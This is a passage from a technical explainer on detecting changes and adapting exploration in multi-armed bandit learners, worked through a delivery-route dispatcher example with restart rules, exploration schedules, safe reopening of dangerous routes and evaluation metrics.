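where α sets the amount of exploration. For five routes and α = 1, the rounds are about 500 steps apart after 10,000 quiet steps and 5,000 apart after a million. The method is close to the schedule ε = 1/√t, except that every alarm restarts it. It doesn't need to know the number of changes, and it loses only about 320 in a million quiet steps of the noisy example.

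The drawback is that the delay in detecting a change grows during long quiet periods, because the learner tries B less and less often until an alarm restarts exploration. A detector that needs 23 results from B would take about 15,000 steps to get them if B improved after 10,000 quiet steps, and about 118,000 if it improved after a million.

In the paper's simulation with 20,000 steps and four changes, Monitored UCB with diminishing exploration lost less than the other methods. Li and colleagues extended the approach to options that change state on their own. But in both simulations, the best option's average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.2 at every change, so the learner could notice the change from its preferred option alone. Neither tests the dispatcher's main problem, in which A stays the same and only B improves.

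### Letting go of old results

After an alarm, the system has to decide which old results to discard. A global restart discards the records of all options, while a local restart discards only the record that triggered the alarm. If only route B has improved, a local restart keeps accurate information about the other routes. If snow has slowed every route, the other records are outdated too, and a global restart removes them at once.

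*Efficient Change-Point Detection* found both versions competitive in simulations, although its guarantee for global restarts is somewhat stronger. If a false alarm triggers a global restart, the noisy dispatcher loses about 90 in reward if UCB-1 has to relearn the four worse routes over the next 10,000 steps. A robot or a large neural network that has to relearn everything could lose far more, and it may behave badly while it relearns.

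A system can also check whether an alarm matters before it restarts. If C improves from 0.3 to 0.4, the detector may correctly detect a change, but A remains the best route. *Diminishing Exploration* adds a skipping rule that compares average rewards after an alarm and restarts the learner only if the best option appears to have changed. With this rule, the guaranteed limit on regret depends on how often the best option changes, rather than on how often any reward changes. To use the rule, designers have to know the smallest gap between the best option and the others, and they may not have that information.

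Value decay works without an alarm by letting the estimate for an unused option drift back towards a default value. Suppose the dispatcher in the noiseless example moves B's estimate 0.1% of the way towards 1 on every step without a trip on B. Starting from 0, the estimate passes A's estimate of 1/2 after about 700 steps, and the dispatcher tries B again. If the trip earns no reward, the dispatcher resets B's estimate to 0 and waits another 700 steps. Doing this for all four neglected routes lowers the average reward by about 0.003 per step, and the delay stays the same however long the system has been running.

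The same mechanism would be dangerous if it also erased warnings. A dispatcher that gradually lost its record of a weak bridge would eventually send a van across it. Restarts carry this risk too. Designers should store records of serious harm separately and require outside evidence before anyone deletes them. They can also save the old estimates or network before a restart, so the system can reuse them if the old conditions return.

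### Matching exploration to the pace of change

Wang and colleagues tie the weight on randomness, λ, to the movement of the best policy. Since the system can't observe that movement, their practical rule replaces it with a signal of drift. The signal is based on how far the system's predictions of future reward miss the mark. At step t, the rule sets

λ = c √(average drift signal over steps 1 to t),

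with a fixed minimum and maximum. The learning algorithm otherwise stays the same, which makes the rule easy to add to existing systems.

Wang and colleagues tested it with four algorithms on 12 tasks, from a simple two-dimensional world to simulated robots, under abrupt, gradual, periodic and mixed changes. They report that it reduced the share of performance lost to drift and sped up recovery after abrupt changes.

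The average in the rule can itself become slow to respond. If the signal has been 0.01 for 10,000 calm steps and then jumps to 1, the rule takes about 300 steps to double λ. After a million calm steps, it takes about 31,000. This is belief inertia in the exploration schedule instead of in the estimates, and averaging over only recent steps would reduce it.

The proof also requires a signal that never understates the true drift. Prediction errors don't meet this condition when only B improves, because the dispatcher's predictions for A stay accurate. The rule therefore still needs a minimum level of exploration to find such changes.

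### Reopening closed options

None of these methods produces evidence about an option that the system is not allowed to use. For a dangerous option, such as the closed bridge on route D, that evidence should come from sources that put nobody at risk.

An inspection is the most direct test. The operator has to decide how often to pay for one. If an inspection costs c, the chance of a repair is r per month and an open route would gain g per month, the cheapest interval is about

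√(2c/(rg)) months.

With c = 100, r = 1% and g = 50, the formula gives 20 months. This sets a date for the next review even if nobody complains about the ban.

Reports from other users can also help. If another company's vans have crossed the bridge 300 times without an accident, the probability that the bridge has been repaired after five years rises from 45% to about 94%. An unrepaired bridge, with a 1% risk per crossing, would have only a 5% chance of producing such a record. The evidence is weaker if the other vans are lighter or if accidents go unreported. A simulation can test many loads without endangering anyone, but it will repeat any mistake in the engineers' model of the bridge.

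After these checks, the operator can reopen the route in stages, for example by sending an unmanned vehicle first and then light vans. If the bridge collapses during an unmanned crossing, the loss is limited to the vehicle, though the crossing doesn't make a collapse less likely. An adaptive shield can automate part of the decision to reopen for dangers that the system can predict from other measurements.

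The system can also ask a person for help, as Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee does. For the dispatcher, asking is better than experimenting when a person can get the answer at lower risk. But the dispatcher won't ask about a danger it doesn't recognise, so the operator still needs flood warnings and scheduled inspections.

Asking for help also takes up people's attention. A system that asks about every unfamiliar road may train its operators to approve requests without reading them, much as hospital staff came to ignore most sepsis alerts. It should ask mainly about choices that could cause serious harm, and default to a safe action if nobody answers.

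### A design for the dispatcher

These methods can be combined into a working design for the noisy dispatcher. In this example, engineers have found all five routes safe, and the designers expect about one large improvement in a million steps.

- **Exploration:** The dispatcher starts with 200 trips on each route to learn the baselines. It then keeps ε at 0.01, so it tries each neglected route about once every 500 steps.
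- **Detector:** It runs the Page–Hinkley test on each neglected route, with an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 3.
- **Response:** After an alarm on B, it takes B for 100 trips in a row. If more than half of them pay, it replaces B's old record with these results and switches to B. Otherwise it returns to A.

When B improves from 0.3 to 0.7, the alarm goes off after about 13 results, or 6,600 steps. The 100 test trips then give the wrong answer in far fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The table shows the expected losses over a million steps.

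| Source of loss | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| Learning the baselines | 160 |
| Random trips at ε = 0.01 | 1,600 |
| About 12 false alarms, each with 100 test trips | 230 |
| One improvement in B, before the alarm | 1,300 |
| Total | about 3,300 |

If B improved halfway through the run, a dispatcher with the same exploration rate and plain averages would keep choosing A for about 500,000 more steps and lose about 100,000. Both dispatchers try B equally often, so most of the benefit comes from the detector and the fresh record.

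A threshold of 3 produces about 12 false alarms for every real improvement, but each false alarm reduces reward by only about 20, because it leads to a short test instead of a restart. Raising the threshold to 5 would nearly eliminate false alarms but add about 1,000 to the reward lost when a real improvement occurs. The higher threshold would be better if test trips were expensive or dangerous.

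Route A needs different settings because it supplies a result on almost every step. With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 15, a test for declines would detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 after about 50 steps and raise fewer than one false alarm per two million steps. After an alarm, the dispatcher would try all the other routes.

If D crosses a weak bridge, the dispatcher leaves D out of both its random trips and its test trips. The operator orders an inspection every 20 months and returns D to the list only after the bridge passes. A repair can still go unnoticed for many months, but no driver has to risk their life to discover it sooner.

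### Where the design can fail

Some improvements will be too short to detect. If B improves for only 3,000 steps, it will usually get worse again before the dispatcher has 13 results, and the missed gain is about 600. Raising ε to 0.05 would cut the delay to 1,300 steps and recover about 340 each time, but it would lose an extra 6,400 per million steps to random trips. More exploration would be worthwhile only if such improvements came about 20 times in a million steps, so missing a single one does not make a dispatcher rigid.

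One missed change can also affect the next detection, because the detector's record then mixes data from old and new conditions. Many proofs avoid this problem by assuming changes are far enough apart for the detector to find each one. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the detectors recovered on their own. When changes were at least 1,000 steps apart, they usually recovered after missing about two in a row.

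Gradual changes are harder to handle. If B improves steadily, a baseline that includes all results so far rises by half as much, so the Page–Hinkley test underestimates the change. A fixed baseline avoids this but may cause repeated alarms before B becomes the best route. According to Huang and colleagues, finding efficient methods for slowly changing environments is largely an open problem.

Methods with broader guarantees can be impractical. AdSwitch works without being given the number of changes, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the run's length, so a run ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much computing. MASTER covers both abrupt and gradual changes, but according to work that Huang and colleagues cite, its test raises no alarm in runs shorter than 143 billion steps. In Huang and colleagues' own simulation with about ten changes, MASTER lost 13,289, more than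 UCB lost without any detector.

An opponent can exploit a detector by triggering false alarms. A rival who controls the payments on B could pay for six trips in a row and then stop paying. The attack would take about 3,000 steps and send the dispatcher on 100 poor trips, at a loss of 20. Repeated attacks would cause about four times the loss from the random trips. The attack would do more damage if every alarm triggered a global restart, because the dispatcher would lose what it had learned about every route each time.

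The dispatcher could limit the number of tests per week and ask a person to investigate repeated alarms on the same route. But an opponent could then use up the week's tests just before conditions really change. If an opponent could harm a driver on B, the operator should verify that B has improved before allowing any test trips.

### How to measure adaptivity

Total reward is a poor measure of adaptivity. A system that never explores can earn the most in a stable test and fail after a change. In a useful test, changes come without warning, only a neglected option improves in some runs, and nothing changes in others. The test should measure the adaptation delay, the loss during recovery, the number of false alarms, and the harm caused by exploration.

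A detector's average delay has to include the changes it misses. Suppose a detector finds 90% of changes after 25 steps and misses the other 10% for 10,000 steps. Its average delay is 25 steps if researchers count only successful detections, but more than 1,000 if they count every change.

Huang and colleagues report an average delay of about 25 steps, counting only successful detections. This is surprisingly low even for those, because after several thousand old results, a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would need about 150 new results to reach their threshold. The share of changes detected and the total loss are therefore better measures of how well their method works.

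Li and colleagues propose a measure called excess regret to isolate the losses that come from adapting. They compare a learner with an otherwise identical one that restarts at exactly the right moments. The difference is the reward the learner loses through forced exploration, late alarms and unnecessary restarts, excluding losses from weaknesses that both learners share. For the dispatcher, it would be useful to report the loss before the alarm and the loss from relearning separately, since a better detector reduces only the first.

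Researchers should count false alarms over long stable periods and report the consequences of each one, since a single unnecessary restart of a hospital system may do more harm than twelve short tests on a safe route.

Researchers should report safety violations separately from reward, because a high reward can hide a rare disaster. They should give the number of violations per exploratory trial and per hour of operation, along with their severity. They should also count harm that occurs while the system keeps to an outdated policy. Otherwise a frozen system, which never explores, would get a perfect safety score even if it kept sending vans over a bridge weakened by a flood.
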